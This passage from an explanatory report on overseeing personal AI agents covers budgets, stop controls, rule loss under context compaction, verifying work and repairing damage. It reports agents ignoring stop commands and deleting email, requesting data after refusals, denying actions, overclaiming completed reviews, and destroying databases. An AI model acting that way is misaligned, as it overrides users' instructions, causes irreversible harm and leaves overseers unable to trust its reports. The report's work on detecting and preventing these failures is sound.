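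The caps for the dinner come from a rough estimate. Writing to eight restaurants, answering them, booking, updating the calendar and inviting the guests takes about 30 actions. Searching and reading menus might take another 100, so a cap of 200 leaves some room. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, $30 buys 6 million tokens, or 30,000 for each of the 200 calls. Stopping on January 9 leaves the user two weeks to book a table personally.

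The harness should count the tokens the agent uses, since the model has no access to that count unless the harness provides it. A sudden cut-off could leave a task half done. For example, the agent might have booked the table but invited only seven of the guests. The harness could therefore warn the agent at 80% of the cap, so that it starts nothing new and uses the remaining tokens to write down what it has done. A cap that is far too low would make the agent stop too early every time.

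#### What a half-hourly timer costs

An agent can run up a large bill while doing almost nothing. Suppose the timer wakes it every 30 minutes, each wake uses 120,000 tokens, and the price is again $5 per million tokens. Each wake costs 60 cents, so 48 wakes a day cost $28.80. The dinner agent would use up its $30 in little more than a day.

| Timer | Wakes a day | Cost a day | Cost over three weeks |
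|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes, day and night | 48 | $28.80 | $604.80 |
| Every 30 minutes from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. | 26 | $15.60 | $327.60 |
| Four times a day | 4 | $2.40 | $50.40 |
| Twice a day | 2 | $1.20 | $25.20 |

With the first setting, checking on the dinner for three weeks would cost slightly more than the dinner's $600 budget. A cap on the agent's payment card wouldn't limit this cost, because the user pays for tokens through a separate account with the model's provider.

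Whether 120,000 tokens is realistic depends on how long the agent's history is. OpenClaw's heartbeat normally runs in the agent's main conversation, so even when the agent wakes and has nothing to do, it may send weeks of messages to the model. With a short history, a wake might use 20,000 tokens, and the cost in the first row would fall to $4.80 a day. Many providers also charge less for text they have processed recently. A user on a subscription may notice only that the agent has used up its allowance.

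With a slower timer, the user can lose a table, because an agent that wakes twice a day will probably miss a restaurant's offer to hold one for an hour. If the harness allows it, it is better to wake the agent when a restaurant replies and use the timer only as an occasional backup.

### When the user says stop

An agent may agree to stop but have no means of doing so. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher pressed the agent Ash to leave a chat server, and Ash agreed. It then announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but answered again whenever someone new addressed it. The harness passed every message to the model, and Ash had no way to filter them or halt itself. Shapira and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed without a way to opt out of responding.

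Typing "stop" works only if the model obeys, and the researcher Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. A stop button in the harness is more reliable, as long as it also disables anything that can restart the agent.

In the case of the two Grok Bots, the owner's refusals did not stop the timer. The owner refused four offers of recurring check-ins in one afternoon, according to a press release from the security company NewCore, *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026). The offers included a morning summary and an evening count of changes to some code, according to SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié*.

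Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that the bot answered, "I won't set that up, and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins." The conversation ended at 4:14 p.m. At 7:46 the next morning, the owner got a security alert that the bot was asking to read his calendar. It then requested access to his email and other apps.

The bot may have kept its promise about the routines it had offered. The new requests came from a separate feature, background check-ins that xAI's servers started automatically. Refusing a routine in the chat didn't turn this feature off, and neither did closing the laptop or muting notifications. NewCore learned from xAI's support team that neither users nor administrators had a setting for it. A switch for team administrators appeared eight days after NewCore first contacted xAI, according to UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests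 without user commands*.

NewCore sells the gateway that blocked and logged the requests, so it has a commercial interest in the story. But xAI confirmed that the check-ins were a built-in feature, so NewCore isn't the only source for the main point.

The owner couldn't find out from the bot whether it had stopped. When asked about that night, it denied contacting any of the apps. NewCore thinks the history available to the model probably didn't include the background runs, in which case the denial was an error rather than a lie.

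A user can test the stop command before giving an agent anything important. The user could have the agent add a line to a notes file every half hour, send the stop command one evening, and check the file the next morning. If lines were added after the command, something other than the conversation is starting the agent. The user then has to find the timer, scheduled job or background program responsible, and disconnect the agent's accounts if that fails.

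### When the user falls silent

A user who doesn't answer may be asleep, busy, annoyed or in trouble, and the agent usually can't tell which. On October 2, 2026, an X user who goes by "Grok's Therapist" and describes themselves as an AI researcher posted an account of two OpenClaw agents that acted on the possibility that the user was in trouble. NDTV retold the account. The user had been sick for several days, which the agents had on record, and went to bed without telling them. At about 11 p.m., one agent asked the other whether it had heard from the user.

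Over the next six hours, according to the post, the agents sent the user more than 60 messages. It is unclear from the post whether that was the total or the number from each agent. One of the last messages began "WAKE UP." The agents also searched the laptop for the user's address and contacts and looked for a way to reach the emergency services, but they couldn't place calls.

This account comes from one person, who also posted the screenshots supporting it. If it is accurate, the agents had no rule for handling silence at bedtime, and each could treat the other's concern as another reason to act. In a similarly structured relay experiment in *Agents of Chaos*, two agents told to respond to each other's messages kept going for about an hour before they shut down the scheduled jobs behind the exchange. A user with two agents therefore needs one shared limit on unanswered messages, since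 a limit of three for each would allow six.

The user in the October case didn't treat the night as a failure and later gave the agents the ability to make calls. Someone who is ill and lives alone might want an agent to check on them. But the agent could call an ambulance for a user who is only asleep and waste an emergency crew's time, so the user should specify what it does if they don't reply. For example, the agent could message the user at 9 a.m. and again an hour later, then call the user's sister and let her decide what to do next.

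For ordinary tasks, the safest rule is to never treat silence as consent. NewCore's gateway enforces this by rejecting any request the owner doesn't approve within three minutes. The two bots got no further on those nights because their owners were asleep and the requests expired.

Three minutes would be too short a wait for the user's reply about the dinner, because the user may be in a meeting when a restaurant writes back. The instruction in the table gives the user 48 hours and one reminder before the agent pauses.

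## Keeping constraints in force during long tasks

Planning the dinner takes about three weeks, long enough that the agent's context fills up and compaction replaces the older messages with a summary. If the summary leaves out a rule such as "if I don't answer, pause", the agent continues without that rule.

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, thinks this is why an agent deleted much of her email in February 2026. Her post about it drew nearly 10 million views, and speakers discussed it on the main stage of a large trade fair, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

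### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue's OpenClaw agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, it was archiving old email from some of her accounts when she asked it to look at her real inbox as well. Willison quotes her request, which asked the agent to check "this inbox too" and suggest what it would archive or delete, and included the instruction "don't action until I tell you to".

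The agent began deleting anyway. A screenshot that Willison describes shows a command to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except emails on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept going. She had to run to the Mac mini hosting it and end its processes.

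Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, while Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue lost her entire inbox. The agent wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", in a message printed in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. The list of emails to keep is consistent with this, because it suggests the agent still had some of its sorting results when it broke the rule about waiting.

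Other details leave room for doubt. When Yue asked afterwards whether it remembered the rule, the agent answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That proves little, since her question repeated the rule and a model's answer may just reflect its prompt. But Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue also wrote that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files and might have missed something. The summary, which OpenClaw saves in the session's transcript, would show whether her rule was missing, but Yue doesn't seem to have published that transcript.

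Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages from her phone, because it leaves the most recent messages intact. The harness may have held her messages until the agent finished its run, or the model may have read them and continued. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told Yue OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". None of her messages was just that word, so sending it alone might have worked.

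### How a summary loses a rule

OpenClaw's *Compaction* and VelvetShark's *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by one of the project's maintainers, describe roughly this sequence:

1. The conversation approaches the most text the model can take in, for example 200,000 tokens.
2. The harness gives the agent a turn, invisible to the user, to save lasting notes to a file.
3. A model summarizes the older messages.
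4. The summary replaces those messages in the context. About the last 20,000 tokens stay word for word.
5. The agent continues from the summary, the recent messages and its standing files, which the harness reloads from disk.

A small test inbox may never fill the context, so a user can run successful trials for weeks without ever reaching the third step.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, used OpenClaw's summary prompt and found that about 100,000 tokens of work with tools shrank to a summary of 631 tokens on average. Histories of 10,000 tokens produced summaries almost as long, at 533 tokens, so longer histories are compressed more. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports the same pattern for four other models. At four characters per token, the eight-line dinner instruction is about 200 tokens. It would take up about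 a third of a 631-token summary, which also has to cover every restaurant, price and reply.

OpenClaw's prompt asks for the user's constraints under a separate heading, but rules still get lost. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest that this happens because a model writing a summary concentrates on what the agent needs in order to continue. The agent can continue without a rule about what not to do, although it needs the rule to continue correctly.

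The goal also appears more often in the history than the rule does. Every search, menu and draft reply refers to the dinner, while the user may have typed "ask me before you pay" only once, at the beginning, where it is more likely to be lost. In one of the tests by Wang and colleagues, 36% of rules survived when they came at the start of the history and 80% when they came at the end, just before the request for a summary.

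A summary can change the goal too. In a session that Wang and colleagues show, the user asked for suggestions about which emails to delete, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam.

### How many rules survive

Wang and colleagues built a test called ConPACT to measure the losses. They wrote 15 rules, such as one telling the agent to draft emails but never send them, and put each rule at the start of 50 long conversations in each of three settings. Then they compacted the conversations, and another model judged whether the rule was still in the compacted version. A human checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with all of them.

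On average, 17% of the rules survived. Two of the eight methods behind this average don't write summaries (one keeps only the last five turns), and they lost nearly all the rules. Without them, the average would be about 23%. The table shows four of the other six.

| Model and prompt that wrote the summary | Chat | Work with tools | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 1.3% | 18.5% | 8.4% |
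| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 0.0% | 36.3% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 28.3% | 53.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 6.7% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

The two models aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-5.4-mini was tested on fewer cases and had to summarize conversations of about 220,000 tokens. Even so, the same model with the same prompt kept nearly every rule in one setting and almost none in another.

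The chat setting was the hardest. Wang and colleagues built each long conversation by joining well over 100 short ones, so hundreds of messages about other things came after the rule. This is artificial, but someone who uses a single chat for the dinner, the school inbox and a tax return creates a similar conversation.

Salle and colleagues studied agents that worked for hours and condensed their own histories into summaries. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and no building on the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two.

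Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule rarely comes back once it is gone. But the losses slow down, so about a third of the rules were left after ten summaries, whereas fewer than 2% would have been if every summary had dropped a third of the remaining rules at random. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The GPT models compacted more often, so they account for more of the late summaries, which may explain part of the rise.

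The benchmark scores showed little sign of any of this. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same however early the harness compacted their histories. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction on one of the three benchmarks, but not on the one with the three rules. An agent can check its progress by rereading its files, but the rules were only in the context. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why.

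#### Rules about the result and rules about the way there

Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, in which users stated 269 constraints. The summaries kept 81% of them, far more than in ConPACT. But they lost 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of the limits on what to touch, while losing only 6% of the requirements for what to build.

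The overall figure is probably higher for several reasons. More than a third of the constraints described the product itself, the judge also accepted constraints that the summary only implied, and the users may have stated theirs more recently. For the dinner, the loss rate for each type of constraint is more informative than the average. "Book 13 seats" describes the result, so it would probably survive. Summaries dropped rules like "ask me before you agree to any charge" about six times as often as constraints that described the result.

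### What agents do once the rule is gone

Losing a rule does no harm if the agent behaves well without it. Wang and colleagues tested this with an inbox task modeled on Yue's. An agent based on gpt-oss-120b had to suggest deletions but not make them until told to. After 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the history. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "Keep going", that didn't authorize any deletions.

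In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 in which the summary left the rule out (37%).

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found almost the same rate with other models and tasks. Each session began with a rule, such as "never email anyone outside the company". A series of harmless jobs followed, then a compaction, and finally a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A script checked what the agent did. In 81 compacted sessions that Chen examined more closely, the agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but they broke 40% of those it had dropped.

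| Rule in Chen's test | Sessions with a violation |
|---|---|
| In the context, no compaction | 0% |
| In the context, then compacted | 30% |
| Never given | 47% |

These are averages over seven models, with 27 sessions per model in each row. After compaction, GLM-5.1 never broke a rule, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 59% of sessions.

The model that writes the summary seems to matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 53% of sessions when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, and in 7% when it worked from its own. The difference is large, though each combination had only 15 sessions. A user who saves money by letting a cheaper model write the summaries could therefore see more rules broken.

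Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database. Models tend to follow these general norms even without being told to. Users of personal agents mostly need rules specific to them, such as requiring their approval for every deposit, which models have not learned in training.

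Chen's summaries were deliberately short, which affects the 30% figure. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as the word limit for summaries fell from 300 to 15. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. None of the three studies includes the models released in autumn 2026, which may write better summaries.

Some commenters recommended a larger context window to Yue. That would postpone compaction, but models can also become less likely to follow rules in a long, uncompacted context. In one test by Wang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b followed a rule given at the start of a full 100,000-token conversation in 73% of cases. It did so in 99.7% of cases when the rule came right after a summary of that conversation.

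### Ways to keep a rule in force

| Remedy | What the studies measured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stressing the rule when first stating it | Survival rose from 24% to 38% in one test | Most rules still disappear |
| Restating it after compaction | Sessions with unauthorized deletions fell from 30 to 13 in 100 | The user has to notice the compaction |
| Pinning it outside the summary | Violations fell from 30% to 0% | Someone has to mark the rule |
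| Having a second model collect the rules | 90% to 95% of rules survived | It may skip rules meant for one task |
| Keeping it in a file that the harness reloads | No direct test | The file can grow too long, or the agent can change it |
| Splitting the task | No test | The rule can get lost between the parts |
| Replacing it with an enforced limit | No test in these studies | It covers only what its author anticipated |

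#### Repeating the rule

Stating a rule several times also helps keep it in force. Most of the gain came within the first 10 repetitions, and there was almost none after about 30. Few users would want to type "ask me before you pay" even 10 times.

VelvetShark instead recommends that OpenClaw users trigger compaction themselves, with the command "/compact", just before giving an important instruction, so that the instruction has as long as possible before the next compaction. This only delays the risk, because by then the instruction will be among the oldest messages, where rules survived least often in the test by Wang and colleagues.

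The command also lets the user say what the summary should focus on. Wang and colleagues tried something similar by adding to Anthropic's prompt a request to preserve every lasting constraint. In the chat setting, the constraints' survival rate rose from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another.

Restating a rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it either. In 13 sessions of the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails after the user had restated the rule. It was still working from the earlier summary, which may have described the task as deleting emails. A user who notices a compaction should therefore also restate the goal, for example "you are only making suggestions".

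#### Pinning

*Pinning* means the harness keeps a rule outside the text it summarizes and reinserts it word for word after every compaction. In Chen's test, no agent broke a pinned rule in 189 sessions. With that sample size, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1.6%.

Pinning also didn't make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of the permitted actions, such as a purchase below the limit, compared with 90% when the rule was simply in the context. Sending the 200-token dinner instruction with each of 200 calls uses 40,000 tokens, which costs only 20 cents at the price assumed earlier.

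Some harnesses pin the user's first message. The one in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task in the context after each compaction and summarizes only what came later. This suits an agent that starts fresh for each job. Pinning would probably not have saved Yue's emails, because she gave her instruction while the agent was already working on something else.

An OpenClaw code change titled *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable* lets users choose which sections of their standing instructions file the harness reinserts after compaction. Its example includes a section called "Red Lines", which would be a sensible place for a rule like "never delete email without my approval".

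Pinning requires deciding what counts as a rule. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads each user message and adds any lasting rule to a separate list, which the harness attaches to the summary. The model was least reliable with rules about actions, such as not sending messages, and missed about 12% of them.

It also looks only for rules that would still apply if the user changed the subject, and it is instructed to ignore anything that concerns just the current task. It would pick up "Always show me a draft before you send it" but might miss "At most $600 for the whole evening", even though that limit has to stay in force for three weeks.

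#### Keeping the rule in a file

VelvetShark's main advice is to write lasting rules into files instead of typing them in the chat. OpenClaw reloads some files, including AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md, from disk at every turn, so compaction can't remove them. None of the three studies tested this arrangement, but Chen tested a similar one, with the rule in the system message, a block of standing text that the harness did not summarize. Compaction caused no extra violations in that test.

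The harness has to reload the file after each compaction, because it is not enough for the agent to have read it once. When Chen delivered the rule as a memory entry that became part of the conversation, violations rose by 45 points after compaction, almost as much as for a rule the user had typed.

The notes that OpenClaw asks the agent to save before compaction are less dependable than a file the user has written, because the agent may omit the rule. If a single large result, such as a long web page, overfills the context, the harness may also have to compact before the agent can save anything. Salle and colleagues' harness saved the complete history to disk, where the agent could look things up. This didn't improve scores, and they don't report whether agents used the history to recover rules.

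The dinner rules could go in the checklist file that the heartbeat uses, since the user will clear that entry after the party. After the deletions, Yue's agent added a rule to its memory file about getting approval. Compaction won't erase that rule, but it is still only a stated constraint.

#### Splitting the task

An agent that finishes before its context fills up doesn't need a summary. In the earlier example, the dinner agent's context starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each call, so it would reach 220,000 tokens if the agent used all 200 calls. If the user splits the job into separate runs for finding a restaurant, booking it and inviting the guests, with at most 70 calls each, the context never exceeds 90,000 tokens.

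Splitting work among several agents looks promising because, in the setting with tools, the best summarizers kept about 90% of rules when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. Salle and colleagues leave testing this approach to future research.

The weak point is the handover, because a brief that the first agent writes for the second is another summary and can lose the same rules. The user should paste the original instruction into each part instead. According to VelvetShark, a helper agent that the main agent starts in OpenClaw receives only two of the standing files, AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, so a rule in MEMORY.md wouldn't reach it.

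#### Replacing the rule with a limit

VelvetShark sums up the limits of all these methods as "Prompts aren't enforcement." The $150 cap on the dinner agent's card, the allowlist of guests and the cap of 24 messages all work the same way after ten compactions as before the first, because they were never in the context.

Removing a separate email tool might not have protected Yue's inbox, because the screenshot shows her agent managing email through terminal commands. Read-only access to the account would have prevented the deletions regardless of what the agent remembered.

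Most of the dinner instruction can't become a limit of this kind. No card or account setting can check for two vegetarian main courses, so that line belongs in a file or a pinned section. If the agent still loses it, the user gets a worse dinner, which is less serious than losing the inbox.

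## Checking the agent's work and undoing mistakes

When the dinner agent reports that everything is arranged, the user still has to check whether it is. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which records all of an agent's outputs and actions, from the outcome, which is the state of things afterwards. For example, an agent can end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked" even though the airline's database contains no reservation.

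The user can inspect most of the dinner's outcome in a few minutes.

| Where to look | The task is complete if | The agent kept the constraints if |
|---|---|---|
| The restaurant's own confirmation | It shows 13 seats on Saturday, January 23, at 7 p.m. | Cancellation is free and the terms contain no charge the user hasn't approved |
| Sent messages, in every channel the agent can use | All 12 guests have an invitation | Nobody else got one, nobody got two, and no message to a restaurant accepts a fee |
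| Card statement, including pending charges | Any deposit the user approved has gone through | There is no other charge |
| Calendar | The dinner is in it | Every earlier appointment is still there |
| Timers and scheduled jobs | The agent has switched off those for this job | It has created no others |

The last column takes more care, because the user has to look for things that shouldn't be there. Searching the sent folder for the 12 names will find the 12 invitations but miss an extra one sent to a former colleague. Reading every message sent since the job began is safer.

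In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often such problems occur in completed tasks. They ran three models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, then examined the runs the benchmark counted as successes. Between 27% and 78% of these contained a violation, such as breaking the company's policy or inventing a detail. The definition of a violation is broad enough to include ignoring a customer's question, and the models are now old.

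### Why the agent's own report isn't enough

Business Insider reported on an Instinct user whose agent read a login code from his email and then said it had used a saved session. A saved session would have kept the agent logged in, so it wouldn't have needed a code. The difference matters because a login code is meant to confirm that the account's owner is present.

A user in this position can check the agent's answer independently. A new code in the inbox shows that someone started a login, and many websites list recent logins. The case also shows that permission to read email can let an agent do more than read it. With a browser, the agent may be able to enter any account that accepts a code sent to that inbox, unless the user moves the codes to a phone app the agent can't reach.

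The answer may have been an error rather than a lie, as may the Grok Bot's denial and Muse's account of how it had seen Jason Aten's messages. A saved session is a plausible reason for a login to work.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents misreport their own work. They gave 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, up to five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as checking mathematical proofs before sign-off. The instructions asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers compared that report with the log of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

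The agent missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, it falsely claimed to have completed the review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined share of false claims and unmentioned gaps ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for the smallest GPT-5.6 model. All the files would have fitted into each model's context, so a lack of room doesn't explain the omissions.

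The false claims also hid worse work, since agents that made them missed the researchers' planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A personal agent could similarly read 30 of 40 emails from restaurants and recommend "the best offer" as if it had read them all.

An agent can also do the work but put the result in the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done." It had uploaded them to a different branch, or version of the project, from the one the user's request depended on. The dinner agent would make the same mistake if it entered the booking in its own calendar. In the study, 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated the task's success.

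#### Asking a second model

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that AI models did badly when asked to read an agent's log and judge whether the task had succeeded, as a user might want them to do. Five models judged runs of simulated customer service in which the agent claimed success and the final state of the database showed whether it had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The models tended to believe an agent that sounded confident.

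When limited to flagging 10% of runs for human review, the best judge caught 13% of the false successes. A simple program trained on the wording of earlier runs caught 72%, although half its alarms were false. The judges were older models, so current ones may do better, but the result still calls for some caution about the figures from Cao and colleagues, who used GPT-5 as a judge.

A second model would probably be more useful if it could look at the calendar and the sent folder. If it has only the log, it should look for an action that changed something. Advani also examined 1,879 failed runs on simulated personal apps by agents based on GPT-4o and other old models. Each agent had recorded whether it thought it had succeeded, and in 75.8% of these failures it recorded success. A typical sign of a false report was that the agent had repeatedly looked up payments or songs and then finished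 without changing anything.

False claims made up almost half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks, but only 3% in phone support, where the simulated customer could see whether the device worked. The customer's ability to check may explain the gap, but only one of the three settings allowed it, so the cause may be something else about phone support. For the dinner, calling the restaurant is an equally independent check and takes two minutes.

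### Keeping a log that the agent doesn't write

The harness should write the log, because a log written by the model is just another of the model's own reports. Each entry needs the time, the exact tool call, the result and any approval the user gave. The log should also cover helper agents and background runs. Some harnesses that Smyth and colleagues tested store helpers' work in separate records, and the researchers had to collect these before they could tell what an agent had read.

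Even a complete log covers only one company's part of the events. Fortune (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and is then charged for one. The payment records don't link the charge to the task, and each company can verify only what happened on its own system. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Until products link these records, a user can save the instruction, approvals and receipts in one folder.

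### What trial runs can show

Before handing over a real task, a user may want to test the agent on a few trial runs. If it completes 20 without a mistake, the user can rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. If the agent fails in a share *p* of all runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^20. For a failure rate of 14%, that is 0.86^20, or about 5%.

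| Clean runs in a row | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The true rate may be far below these limits. But a single failure among the 20 runs would raise the limit to about 22%.

A failure rate that sounds low can still matter when an agent repeats a job. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. An agent that fails in 5% of its weekly runs has a 93% chance of failing at least once in a year.

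Trials are good at finding frequent faults but often miss rare ones. A fault that affects half of all runs has a 97% chance of appearing within five trials, while one that affects 1 run in 100 has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20. If each run of the dinner task used its full $30 token allowance, those 20 trials would cost $600, as much as the dinner. It makes more sense to run a few trials and use enforced limits to guard against rare but serious mistakes.

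The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the agent remembers the first run, or every run uses the same three emails, 20 runs provide much less evidence than the table suggests. But a single run is not enough, because agents in AM-Bench often followed a constraint in one run and broke it in the next.

Even many successful trials are weak evidence that an agent can handle a task of a different size or kind. Summer Yue's agent handled a small test inbox well for weeks before it deleted email from her real one. A trial for the dinner should therefore use a full-sized inbox and include awkward cases, such as two friends called Sam, a fully booked restaurant and one that charges for empty seats. Anthropic recommends testing both cases where the agent should do something and cases where it shouldn't. The user can run these tests safely by letting the agent read the real accounts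 but only write drafts, then checking whom it would have contacted.

### What users could see, stop and undo in 695 incidents

Trials can't anticipate everything, so it also matters what the user can do after something goes wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, classifies such failures. The researchers searched two public databases of AI incidents and checked the cases against news reports and other sources. They sorted the 695 relevant incidents into 12 types of failure, or *failure modes*. An incident could belong to more than one.

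They also coded each incident by *autonomy*. It was low if a person took part in each step, and high if the agent led the work while the person only delegated, approved or watched. These are the eight modes closest to personal agents:

| Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation: the agent does or reaches more than the user delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
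| Undetected failure: nobody notices an error before it has effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Insufficient control: the user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention: the error is visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Overextended authority: a permission for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Failed intervention: an attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person doesn't work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
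| No effective repair: the people affected can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Limited visibility: the user can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 | 19 |

The counts cover only reported incidents, so they don't measure how common each failure is. Public databases probably overrepresent severe cases, consumer products and English-language stories, and include few mistakes that companies caught internally. The bias is especially clear for undetected failures, because an incident enters a database only after someone notices it. The researchers' search also missed relevant cases. They checked 280 of the 2,775 records the search hadn't selected and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests it missed about 230 in total. All 23 fit the existing categories.

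Their definition of an agent is also much wider than this report's. The 695 incidents include conversations with chatbots, a portrait editor that lightened a student's skin, and a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot.

All 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that reducing autonomy changes the form a failure takes without ruling out any type. For example, the insufficient control mode includes both an Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m. until police unplugged it and a coding agent that deleted a company's database despite an order to change nothing. But the researchers derived their categories mostly from low-autonomy incidents and defined them broadly, so some overlap was likely. The overlap also doesn't mean the two levels are equally risky, since the agent was working with high autonomy in 54 of the 60 cases where an error became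 visible too late to stop.

Their main claim is that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on the agent's setup as well as the model. They cite a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If Operator had only been able to report what it found, the same request would have produced a list.

The incidents aren't a direct test of this claim, because they involve different products, tasks and years, and nobody repeated one with other settings. The claim needs little statistical support when it comes to stopping and undoing. A better model may be less likely to delete a file permanently, but it can't bring the file back if no backup exists. The experiment by Qu and colleagues supports the claim about overreach more directly, because the same model overreached far more often in one harness than in another.

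### Repairing the damage

Suppose the user discovers on January 7 that the agent has booked tables at two restaurants and sent all 12 guests the address of the wrong one. The repair should go in this order:

1. Stop the process, including its timers and any helper agents.
2. Withdraw its access to email, the calendar and the card.
3. List what it did, using the log and the accounts themselves.
4. Tell the people affected.
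5. Reverse whatever can be reversed.

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* recommends a similar start after a suspected break-in, by stopping the program, closing it off from outside connections and restricting who can message it. The next steps are to replace passwords and access keys, then run an audit. If the user corrects the invitations first, an agent that is still running may notice the "missing" ones and send them again.

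As with Michael Gu's WhatsApp connection, the user should disconnect each account at both ends, but the agent may still keep what it has already copied. According to the AI Incident Database, the product founder Claire Vo disconnected Instinct from her Google account, and three hours later it summarized her emails. The last email it had stored dated from before the disconnection, so it was probably using old copies. To have those copies deleted, a user has to ask separately, preferably after saving the log.

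Here the list would contain two bookings, 12 invitations, a calendar entry and perhaps a deposit. Telling the guests comes before dealing with the bookings, because guests may already be arranging babysitters or train tickets. One short message with the correct address is enough, and the user should send it personally. Cancelling the second restaurant can wait an hour, as long as the user does it before any fee applies.

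The one exception to this order is an undo option that is about to expire, such as a button to retract a message. The user should use it as soon as the agent has stopped.

### Choosing actions that can be undone

How much the last step can achieve depends mostly on choices the user or designer made earlier.

| Action | Easier to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Removing files or email | Moving them to the trash, without permission to empty it | Deleting them permanently |
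| Changing files | Keeping a backup the agent can't reach | Keeping the backup under the same login |
| Sending a message | Holding it in a queue first | Sending it at once |
| Paying | A hold on the card, or a refundable deposit | A non-refundable payment |
| Booking | Free cancellation until a stated date | A fee from the moment of booking |
| Giving up a place in a queue | Asking the user first | Giving it up and trying to get it back |

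Several incidents in the Carnegie Mellon study are examples of the right-hand column. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted a whole section of the user's drive, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. A Cursor agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, using one access key that covered both.

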